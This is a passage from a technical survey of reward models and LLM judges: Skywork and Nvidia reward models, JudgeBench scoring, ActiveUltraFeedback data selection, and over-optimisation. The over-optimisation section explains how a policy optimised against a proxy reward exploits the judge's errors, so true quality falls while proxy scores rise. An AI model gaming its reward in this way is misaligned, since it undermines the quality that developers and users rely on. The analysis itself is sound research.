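RewardBench 2 offers a further check. Its prompts, most of them new, were released in June 2025, a month before the reward models and after the team had run its main ablations. The standard 8B model still beat INF-ORM there by 7.6 points, which is hard to attribute to memorised test items. The gains were larger, between 13 and 19 points, on four of the five older benchmarks with room for improvement. Overlap with the test data may explain part of those larger gains, but the benchmarks also differ in what they measure.

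### Reinforcement learning and human judgements

When Wang wrote, he could also object that Skywork had not used its reward models to train anything, but a later version of the paper includes such a test. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then applied reinforcement learning using four reward models. The last two columns of the table give the average over four chat benchmarks, including two versions of Arena Hard.

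| Reward model | Its benchmark average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's official chat model | – | 40.2 | 51.2 |

For both base models, training with a reward model that had a higher benchmark average produced a better model. With the best reward model, both slightly outperformed the official chat versions from Meta and Alibaba. The results show no sign of the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found with PPO. The Llama-based reward model was the most useful for training Qwen, and the older Llama-based one made the Llama model worse.

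However, the test probably favours Skywork's newer reward models. The training prompts came from Skywork's own preference pool, and reward models tend to work better on prompts like those they were trained on, as Malik and colleagues observed. The researchers report only one result for each combination, and language models grade the chat benchmarks. They also did not try a prompted judge as the source of rewards. The result does not carry over to labelling. In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, discussed in a later section, models trained on preference data labelled by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model performed worse than models trained on data labelled by a lower-scoring judge.

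The team compared several judges with human preferences on a private test set. The Llama 3.1 8B version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, the Qwen3 4B version 75.6% and the Qwen3 1.7B version 71.0%. GPT-4o agreed 74.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.1%. Because the test set is private, its items can't have leaked into public data, which makes the Llama version's lead over the prompted judges more credible. But if the people who labelled it followed Skywork's annotation protocol, the reward models had an advantage over GPT-4o because they had already learned that protocol's preferences.

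## Generative reward models and the JudgeBench test of correctness

Skywork's 8B reward model matched a panel of prompted judges overall but trailed it by six points on the correctness part of PPE, where every answer is either right or wrong. A judge that writes out its reasoning has an advantage on such questions because it can redo a calculation or trace a program before it decides. Developers train generative reward models to use this advantage well. The model writes criteria or an analysis, then a verdict, and training rewards it when the verdict agrees with a known preference.

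Nvidia first trained generative reward models to imitate the annotators' justifications, but these were weaker judges than its scalar models. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia's researchers let the model write its own analysis and based the reward only on its final scores.

### Training a judge on its own analyses

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a 49-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by shrinking Llama 3.3 70B and training it to reason at length. They trained it using the HelpSteer3 annotators' ratings of each response's helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and their comparisons of the two responses.

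The judge receives a conversation, one or two responses and a set of scoring guidelines. It writes an analysis of each response and gives each a helpfulness score. If there are two responses, it also gives a ranking from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The ranking scale has no value for a tie, and the instructions require the judge to favor one response even if it has given both the same score.

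During training the judge writes eight judgements of the same material, and each one earns

reward = −100 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|

Suppose annotators gave the correct answer about Mont Blanc a 5 and the wrong answer a 2, and called the correct one much better. Three of the judge's attempts might earn these rewards:

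| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Ranking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 5 | 2 | 1 | – |
| First attempt | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Second attempt | 3 | 4 | 4 | −7 |
| Third attempt, scores not in the required format | 5 | 2 | 1 | −100 |

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each judgement's reward with the average for the group of eight. It makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely, including every word of their analyses, and those with below-average rewards less likely. The judge thus learns ways of analysing a response that tend to lead to accurate scores. The reward doesn't depend on the analysis itself, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right scores gets the same reward as a sound one.

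The reward also depends on how far the model's ranking is from the annotators' ranking, with no bonus for picking the right winner. If annotators found the first response slightly better (a 3), a model that answers 4 picks the wrong winner and loses one point, while a model that answers 1 picks the right winner but overstates the difference and loses two. On close pairs, this encourages cautious rankings more than correct ones.

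Training on the whole dataset took 3,264 hours on machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, compared with 30 hours for the scalar model trained on the same data.

### What the written analysis added

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting point for their scalar reward models. The table compares three judges trained on all of HelpSteer3. The middle four columns are RM-Bench categories.

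| Judge | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 68.9 |
| Generative, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| Generative, from the 49B reasoning model | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 75.1 |

The generative judge built on the reasoning model beat the scalar model by almost nine points in both math and code, but not in chat or safety. This fits the idea that writing helps when the judge can work through the problem.

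When both started from the same model, however, the generative judge scored 15.5 points lower than the scalar one on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons before answering. They did not train a scalar model from the 49B reasoning model, so their results don't show how much of the 49B generative judge's lead comes from its written analysis and how much from a better starting model.

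Writing an analysis did not remove the preference for elaborate style either. The scalar model trained only on the multilingual comparisons scored 86.2 on RM-Bench's chat pairs, while no generative model scored above 77.2. On the Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looks more impressive, the same scalar model scored 80.0, compared with 75.9 for the best generative model.

### How DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and OpenRubrics differ

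Wang and colleagues took much of their method from DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, DeepSeek-GRM first writes the principles that a good response should meet, then critiques and scores each response against them. Its developers added a small scalar model, MetaRM, which rates the written judgements so that only the more reliable ones count towards the final score. MetaRM raised the judge's accuracy on the correctness part of PPE from 60.4 to 63.2.

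RM-R1 solves a reasoning problem itself before looking for errors in the responses, while for a chat prompt it writes a rubric. Its results suggest that the starting model matters. The 32-billion-parameter version built on a reasoning model scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1 for the version built on an ordinary chat model.

Meta trains J1 to reduce position bias. J1 judges each pair of responses in both orders and earns a consistency reward only if it picks the better response both times. Nvidia's reward has no consistency term.

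In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, without using reinforcement learning. They first showed a language model a prompt with better and worse responses and asked for criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a 100-word limit. Others are unstated principles, such as explaining why low air pressure lowers the boiling point.

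The same language model then judged the responses using only the rubric. If it picked the wrong response, the researchers discarded the example, since the rubric had evidently left out what made the better response better. They trained the rubric writer to produce the remaining rubrics from the prompt alone, and the judge to reproduce the correct verdicts. After training, the rubric writer needs to write only one rubric per prompt, however many responses the judge compares.

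This addresses Yue and colleagues' finding that criteria written in advance often left out what distinguished the responses. The rubric writer still works without seeing the responses, but it was trained on rubrics written with the responses in view. The resulting judge, Rubric-RM-8B, averaged 70.1 over ten tests, half of them about following instructions. The Qwen3 model it was built on averaged 57.7 when prompted to write a rubric and then judge. RM-R1 averaged up to 61.7 with 7 billion parameters and up to 71.7 with 14 billion.

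*OpenRubrics* compares only generative judges, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat scalar scores. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 8B scalar model scored about 66 for precise instructions and 98 for Focus. Rubric-RM-8B scored about 34 and 82, though differences in how the two judges handled the four responses may explain part of the gap. Rubric-RM-8B also learned some of its preferences from scalar judges. For their science and medical prompts, Liu, Xu and colleagues used two scalar reward models, one of them Skywork's experimental 40M version, to choose the best and worst responses.

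### Pairs with one correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question. They had GPT-4o answer questions with known answers several times each, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each question. They reasoned that a model that often fails a question will also have trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

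| Subject | Pairs | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | College-level exams in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options per question |
| Reasoning | 98 | Logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | Mathematics competitions |
| Coding | 42 | Programming contests |

Some answers were correct but failed the automatic check because of their formatting. In a pair containing such an answer, a judge could use format alone to pick the answer marked correct. The team therefore also had GPT-4o-mini check every answer, and dropped those on which the two checks disagreed.

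Drawing all the answers from one model makes the test harder for that model as a judge. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude outscored GPT-4o by 64.3% to 56.6% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o outscored Claude by 53.9% to 44.8% on the new pairs. GPT-4o's score on the standard test therefore probably understates how well it judges other models' answers.

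### How a judge can score below 50%

Generative judges evaluate every JudgeBench pair twice, once in each order. A judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or if it picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The pair counts as wrong if the judge picks a different winner each time or declares two ties.

Leaving ties aside, a judge's score is therefore the share of pairs on which it keeps its verdict in both orders, multiplied by its accuracy on those pairs. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs and right on two-thirds of those, its JudgeBench score is 0.60 × 0.67, or 40%. Averaging its accuracy over the two orders, as Huang and colleagues did for their legal pairs, would give the same judge 60%, because it is right on each inconsistent pair in one of the two orders.

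The chance level also changes, because a judge that flips a coin for every verdict is right in both orders only a quarter of the time and scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero. GPT-4o with simple instructions scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That is true only if the guesser picks the same response in both orders. PandaLM, an early judge fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 13.1%, which means that it mostly contradicted itself or declared ties.

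Order can't affect a scalar model, so one that guessed would score 50%. The rule lowers only the scores of generative judges. Whether this is fair depends on how a developer plans to use them. If the judge in the example labelled each pair once, in random order, 60% of its labels would be right. If the developer ran both orders and discarded the inconsistent pairs, 67% of the remaining labels would be right, but the developer would lose 40% of the pairs. The correct labels that remained would cover 40% of the original pairs, which is the judge's JudgeBench score.

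### The 2025 results by subject

Published JudgeBench averages for the same judge can differ by several points because some researchers weight every pair equally and others weight every subject equally. The table shows both averages. The average over pairs for Skywork's model and the averages over subjects for Nvidia's models are calculated from their scores in each subject.

| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Average of subjects | Share of all pairs |
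|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | Prompted judge | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Nvidia 49B, 32 judgements | Generative reward model | 70.8 | 83.7 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| Nvidia 49B, one judgement | Generative reward model | 71.4 | 73.5 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
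| Nvidia 70B, English data | Scalar reward model | 70.8 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 56.6 |

On JudgeBench, J1-Llama-70B scored 60.0, about the same as GPT-4o, and the smaller J1-Llama-8B scored 42.0. Training a judge to write out its reasoning therefore did not guarantee a high score.

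How the scores are averaged matters most for Skywork's model. It trails OpenAI's o3-mini by 6.2 points when each subject counts equally, but by only 2.3 points, or eight pairs, when each pair counts equally. Coding has 42 of the 350 pairs, and o3-mini got all of them right. Each model's score over all 350 pairs has a standard error of a little over two points.

The reasoning models lead clearly on logic puzzles and code. Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and the highest, its score rose by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by less than five on knowledge and less than four on mathematics. Reasoning can help a judge check whether a program handles an edge case, but it can't supply a fact about pharmacology that the judge never learned.

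That makes the scalar model's lead on knowledge hard to explain, because an 8-billion-parameter model surely holds less knowledge than o3-mini. Older scalar models were also unexpectedly strong on knowledge. GRM-Gemma-2B, with only 2 billion parameters, scored 63.0, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule about order probably accounts for some of this, since Claude loses credit whenever its verdict changes with the order. The scalar models may also have learned to detect signs of error in the writing, such as an explanation that doesn't quite support its final option. A little of the Skywork model's lead may also depend on the questions' answer template, since its score fell by 4.6 points when Zhilin Wang removed the repeated letters.

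Three judges based on Llama 3.1 8B allow a closer comparison of methods. Across all pairs, the prompted model scored 40.9, a version that Skywork fine-tuned to write judgements scored 53.4, and Skywork's first scalar reward model scored 62.3. But in coding, that scalar model got exactly half the pairs right, as did three of the other four scalar models that Tan and colleagues tested. The standard way of training reward models two years ago evidently taught them almost nothing about whether a contest program works.

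Tan and colleagues also asked whether recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. They had four models solve the problems, and the overall scores for solving and judging were close. GPT-4o, for example, scored 54.6 as a solver and 56.6 as a judge. All four models scored higher at judging than at solving in mathematics, but lower in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems and judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. For code, a developer would do better to run tests than to ask such a judge.

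### Evidence from 2026

Huang and colleagues' 1,331 legal pairs can be used to compare newer models that share a base, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B itself, prompted to reason before judging, got 75.7% of the pairs right. Two reward models built on it were about level with each other, at 78.3% for Nvidia's generative Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM and 78.1% for Skywork's scalar model. The generative model did better on legal drafting (75.8% to 72.6%), and the scalar model did better on predicting judgments and sentences (79.7% to 76.5%).

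Earlier generative reward models transferred less well. RM-R1 with 7 billion parameters scored 68.2%, only 2.4 points above the Qwen2.5 model it was built on. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest on the test, had no special training as a judge. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the responses were shown, so they can't be compared with JudgeBench scores.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped much more than letting it reason. A reference answer raised Qwen3-14B's score from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 without one. Reasoning had raised it by less than a point. With the reference, GPT-5.2 gained 8.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 5.0 points. The exception was legal drafting, where many different texts can be good and two of the five models did worse with the reference. A developer who has trusted answers to some of the prompts should therefore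 include them in the judge's instructions, or compare the answers with a program if they are short enough.

Ability to solve tasks was also less closely related to ability to judge answers here. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 83.5% on pairs about legal knowledge, compared with 76.5% for the general Qwen3-8B. But it scored only 54.8% on drafting, and its overall score was slightly lower than Qwen3-8B's.

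### Taking several judgements

A generative judge samples its words with some randomness, so it can give the same responses different scores on repeated runs. Developers then take a majority vote or average the scores.

Voting makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, which helps when its errors are occasional slips but hurts when it is usually wrong about a pair. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, a majority of 33 attempts will be right about 88% of the time. But if it has only a 40% chance, because it misunderstands something about the question, the majority will be right only about 12% of the time.

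Averaging also makes ties between responses much rarer, because the average of 32 judgements on Nvidia's scale can take 129 values, compared with five for a single judgement.

| Judge | Test | One judgement | Several | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | PPE, correctness | 72.9 | 73.7 | 32 |
| J1-Llama-8B | PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 61.9 | 32 |
| Nvidia 49B | RM-Bench | 82.7 | 84.0 | 32 |
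| Nvidia 49B | JudgeBench | 75.1 | 78.6 | 32 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 73.0 | 5 |

J1-Llama-70B gained 0.8 points for 32 times the computation, which few developers would find worthwhile. Nvidia's judge gained 3.5 points on JudgeBench, or 12 pairs. It gained ten reasoning pairs and lost one knowledge pair. o3-mini's longer reasoning showed the same pattern, so it makes sense to take several judgements only for problems that involve many steps. Rubric-RM-8B's gain suggests that five judgements may be enough.

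Wang and colleagues estimate that one written judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a score from a scalar model of similar size, so 32 judgements take more than 3,200 times as much. Using 32 judgements, Nvidia's judge got 275 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs right. Skywork's scalar model, which has about a sixth of the parameters, also got 275 right with only one pass per response.

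### Which judge to use during training

Reinforcement learning multiplies the computation required. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with their English reward model, it generated four responses to each of 64 prompts at every step. They stopped at step 430, by which point the reward model had scored about 110,000 responses. Generating 32 written judgements for each response would have required 3.5 million judgements. In May 2025 the researchers considered generative judges much less practical for this purpose, recommended them for small evaluations, and used only scalar models for rewards.

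Training with a scalar reward model could make answers much longer. The English reward model produced the best results on Arena Hard, but the trained model's answers there grew from about 3,000 characters to 10,200. When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the trained model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composers. The preferred responses in the reward model's training data were only 9 to 19% longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning turned this mild preference for length into answers far longer than those the reward model had been trained on. With the multilingual reward model, whose preferred responses were only 3.6% longer, answers on Arena Hard became slightly shorter.

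The researchers suggest that beginners may welcome the extra explanation, and that readers can skip what they don't need. That may be true of the folk tune, but it is hard to believe of answers that average more than three times the length. The researchers did not train a model with their generative judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written analysis would have kept the answers shorter.

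Nvidia decided that the expense was justified for some of the training of Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. It used GRPO to turn Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, into a generative reward model that scores and ranks two responses much as the 49B judge does. The new judge compares each response only with the next one in a ring, so 16 responses need 16 comparisons instead of 120. Nvidia used it for open-ended conversation, and used programs to check mathematics, code and whether responses followed exact instructions.

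DeepSeek described a similar split for DeepSeek-V3.2 the same month. It used fixed rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt to judge everything else. Both companies thus use written judgements mainly where no program can check the answer, although on JudgeBench and RM-Bench such judgements show the clearest benefit in mathematics, logic and code.

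## ActiveUltraFeedback: a higher-scoring reward model that gave worse training data

A high score on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2 is useful to a developer only if training on the judge's scores also produces good models. Melikidze and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, reported a case where it did not. To annotate a large synthetic preference dataset, they tried Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The models they fine-tuned on its labels were markedly worse, so they used a prompted judge instead, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored almost ten points lower on the same benchmark. Nvidia had made the opposite switch in 2024, replacing a prompted judge with a reward model because of a benchmark score.

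### The UltraFeedback recipe

The project builds on *UltraFeedback*, a dataset for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators because open-source developers could not afford human labels on a large scale. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. They deliberately included strong and weak models from the same families so that each family's writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. A reward model trained on the data then could not use style as a shortcut for judging quality.

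GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses together, using a written description of what each score meant, and gave a reason for each score. The response with the higher average across the aspects counted as better, and the dataset yielded about 340,000 preference pairs.

Scoring the aspects separately seems to have helped a little. A reward model trained partly on the averaged aspect scores predicted human preferences correctly in 71.0% of test pairs, versus 69.9% for one trained on a single overall score. But GPT-4 gave the overall scores to one response at a time, without the other three in view, so either difference could explain the gap.

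Cui and colleagues also asked three students to judge 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement is 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good an annotator as any one of the students, who had no special expertise.

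### Choosing two responses out of thirty

Melikidze and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each one. The models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only two of the 30 responses to each prompt enter the dataset, and the study is mainly about how to choose them. UltraFeedback's rule, as the team tested it, is to score four random responses and pair the best with a random one of the other three.

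The paper's own methods predict each response's score before any annotation. A frozen reward model, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, converts each response into a list of numbers, and twenty small neural networks each predict a score from that list. The average of their predictions is the estimated score, and the spread measures the uncertainty. After each batch of 64 prompts, the annotator labels the selected pairs, and the small networks train on all the labels collected so far.

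One method, DeltaUCB, selects the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap in score. Suppose the networks estimate scores of 2.0 ± 0.3 for response A, 1.5 ± 1.0 for B and −1.0 ± 0.2 for C. B could be as high as 2.5 and C as low as −1.2, a gap of 3.7. The largest plausible gap between A and C is 3.5, so DeltaUCB selects B and C, although A has the highest estimate. Another method, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for every response from within its plausible range and selects the response with the highest score, then draws again and selects the one with the lowest.

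To compare the methods, the team fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on each dataset and averaged the results on GSM8K, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and ran it on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model, along with the Qwen judge's scores, out of 5, for the chosen and rejected responses.

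| Selection method | Responses to score per prompt | Chosen, mean score | Rejected, mean score | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Highest and lowest of all 30 | 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Double Thompson Sampling, which seeks two strong responses | 2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
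| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The methods that produced the best chat models all paired a good response with a bad one. Double Thompson Sampling found excellent responses, but the rejected one was nearly as good as the chosen one, so DPO had little to learn from the difference. A separate run also suggests that a wide quality gap helps. DRTS gained 11.2 points with all 30 models in the pool, 9.0 with only the five largest and five smallest, and 1.7 with the 15 largest.

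AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of the DPO gain for each of the three best methods in the table. A language model judges that test, so a dataset labelled by another language model may have an advantage there.

### How the prompted judge scores a response

The team changed two parts of GPT-4's original procedure. Their Qwen judge sees one response at a time, and it gives no reasons. For each of the four aspects, its instructions contain a scoring guide and allow only a single digit as output. The score is the probability-weighted average of the digits:

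aspect score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

The probabilities come from the judge's raw outputs for these five digits, rescaled to add up to 1. The response's overall score is the plain average of its four aspect scores.

For example, one correct answer about the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc might explain the effect of low air pressure, while another gives only the temperature. The probabilities in this example are invented.

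| Aspect | With explanation | Temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 10% on 3, 50% on 4, 40% on 5: **4.30** | 20% on 3, 60% on 4, 20% on 5: **4.00** |
| Truthfulness | 10% on 4, 90% on 5: **4.90** | The same: **4.90** |
| Honesty | 20% on 4, 80% on 5: **4.80** | The same: **4.80** |
| Instruction following | 30% on 4, 70% on 5: **4.70** | The same: **4.70** |
| Overall | **4.675** | **4.60** |

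If the judge wrote only its most likely digit, both answers would get 4, 5, 5 and 5 and tie. The weighted average puts the answer with the explanation slightly ahead. This matters because the judge gives strong models' responses so many fives. On RewardBench 2, the weighted average scored 74.4, while taking the most likely digit scored 69.8.

The judge's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.5% when it used reasoning, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. On 88% of prompts, the reasoning judge put nearly all the probability on one digit for every aspect of both responses, so the weighted averages were again practically whole numbers.

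However, the fall doesn't show that reasoning made the judge's verdicts worse, because the study counts ties as failures and the reasoning judge tied on 11.3% of pairs. If each tie counted as half a success, the reasoning judge would score 79.2% and the other judge would stay at 76.7%. The judge that wrote plain digits without reasoning would score 82.7%, so this test isn't good evidence for the weighted average either. The RewardBench 2 result is better evidence for it.

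The extra compute is a stronger argument against reasoning. The team scored all 30 responses to every prompt in advance so that they could compare selection methods, which took about 7.3 million calls and 600 GPU-hours without reasoning. Reasoning was about fifteen times slower, so it would have taken roughly 9,000 GPU-hours.

### What the team reported about Skywork's labels

Melikidze and colleagues tested their judge alongside the Skywork reward model on RewardBench 2. They give Skywork's score as 83.9, compared with 84.1 in Skywork's own report.

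| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-235B-A22B, prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 65.6 | 36.9 | +28.7 |
| Focus | 98.3 | 79.2 | +19.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 68.9 | +8.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 93.1 | +3.6 |
| Factuality | 84.4 | 85.1 | −0.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 83.3 | −2.1 |
| Average | 83.9 | 74.4 | +9.5 |

The paper then states that using Skywork's scores as annotations caused "significant degradation of the fine-tuned models in our early experiments". This statement is the only published evidence of the degradation. The paper gives no benchmark results for the models trained on Skywork's labels, and it doesn't say how many there were, which method selected the pairs, or whether the models performed worse than before the training or only worse than those trained on the Qwen judge's labels.

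The finding is therefore weak evidence. Early experiments often have badly tuned settings, and the team later tuned its DPO training on UltraFeedback data. Still, the researchers had no obvious reason to prefer this result. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model would have needed much less compute than a 235-billion-parameter judge, and they trusted Skywork's models enough to build their score predictor on one.

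The result also conflicts with Skywork's own reinforcement learning experiments, in which the same reward model was the most useful of four. Those experiments didn't compare it with a prompted judge, so both results could be right.

### Over-optimisation

One possible explanation is that selecting responses with extreme scores also selects the judge's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed quality judgments for far more responses than people could label, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined the better response as the one it preferred. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

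They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued, even though the proxy's score was still going up. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

gold score = d (α − β d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the model would normally write. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and larger proxies have a lower β.

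With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 30 gives a gold score of 1.07, still rising toward the maximum of 1.25. With β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 12 responses, and picking the best of 30 gives a slightly lower score.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The simpler one is random error. If the variance of true quality is four times the variance of the judge's error, a response that scores 2.0 above average is on average only 1.6 better. Selecting more strictly by score still yields better responses on average, so this kind of error cannot make the gold score fall.

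The fall must have a further cause, and the researchers think it is mainly that selection picks responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the effect persists with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper derives a law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, and the law fits the measurements closely.

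DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

How strongly ActiveUltraFeedback selects for the annotator's errors depends on how it chooses pairs. If the annotator scores all 30 responses and the highest and lowest form the pair, the selection pressure is about as strong as in best-of-30 for both the top and bottom responses. DRTS and DeltaUCB show the annotator only two responses, but the small networks are trained on its earlier labels and tend to pick responses that differ most by its standards. If an annotator overrates confident-sounding answers, the networks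 will tend to pair very confident answers with hesitant ones. With random pairs, the annotator only ranks two given responses, so its errors are selected for much less strongly.

The results with the Qwen judge hint at over-optimisation. Using the responses it scored highest and lowest out of 30 lowered the model's IFEval score by 1.6 points, whereas DRTS raised it by 5.0. But the gain from DRTS had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across repeats with different random seeds, and taking the extremes still did well on average. There are no corresponding results for Skywork.

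Model size might favour the Qwen judge, which has almost 30 times as many parameters as the Skywork model. Larger proxies held up better in the 2022 experiments, but those had all learned from the same gold labels in the same way. These two judges differ in almost every respect, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Other explanations for the reversal

Melikidze and colleagues did not test any explanation, so the alternatives also have to be judged on indirect evidence.

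A difference in score scale probably isn't the cause. Skywork's scores have no fixed range, while the Qwen judge's run from 1 to 5. But DPO and the small networks, which learn with the Bradley-Terry loss, use only the order of the two responses, so stretching or shifting an annotator's scores would leave every label unchanged. The scale could have mattered only if the early experiments used the scores in another way, such as with a fixed threshold.

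Mismatched lineage, which made PPO work badly in Malik and colleagues' experiments with Tulu, seems no more likely to explain the worse data. The annotator that worked well in ActiveUltraFeedback was a Qwen model, which is even less closely related to Tulu than Skywork's model is. Skywork's model descends from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, like the reward models that worked badly with PPO. The responses in ActiveUltraFeedback also come from 30 other models and stay fixed, whereas PPO keeps changing the text that the reward model scores.

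Unfamiliar responses are a more plausible cause. To increase variety, the team instructed each of the 30 models to be especially helpful, truthful or honest. One of these instructions is to use words such as "I guess" and "perhaps" when unsure, and it allows the answer "I don't know". The Qwen judge's scoring guide for honesty gives credit for well-placed uncertainty. Skywork's reward model receives only the prompt and the response, and might score hedged answers lower. Comparing its labels on hedged and unhedged responses would test this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

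The benchmark may also have measured the wrong skills for this job. More than four-fifths of Skywork's lead comes from the Focus and precise-instructions domains. Focus measures the ability to spot off-topic answers, which matters much less in ActiveUltraFeedback because its candidates all answer the same prompt. The two judges are level on Factuality, the domain that best predicted usefulness in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment. This could explain why Skywork's higher score brought no benefit, but not why its labels did harm.

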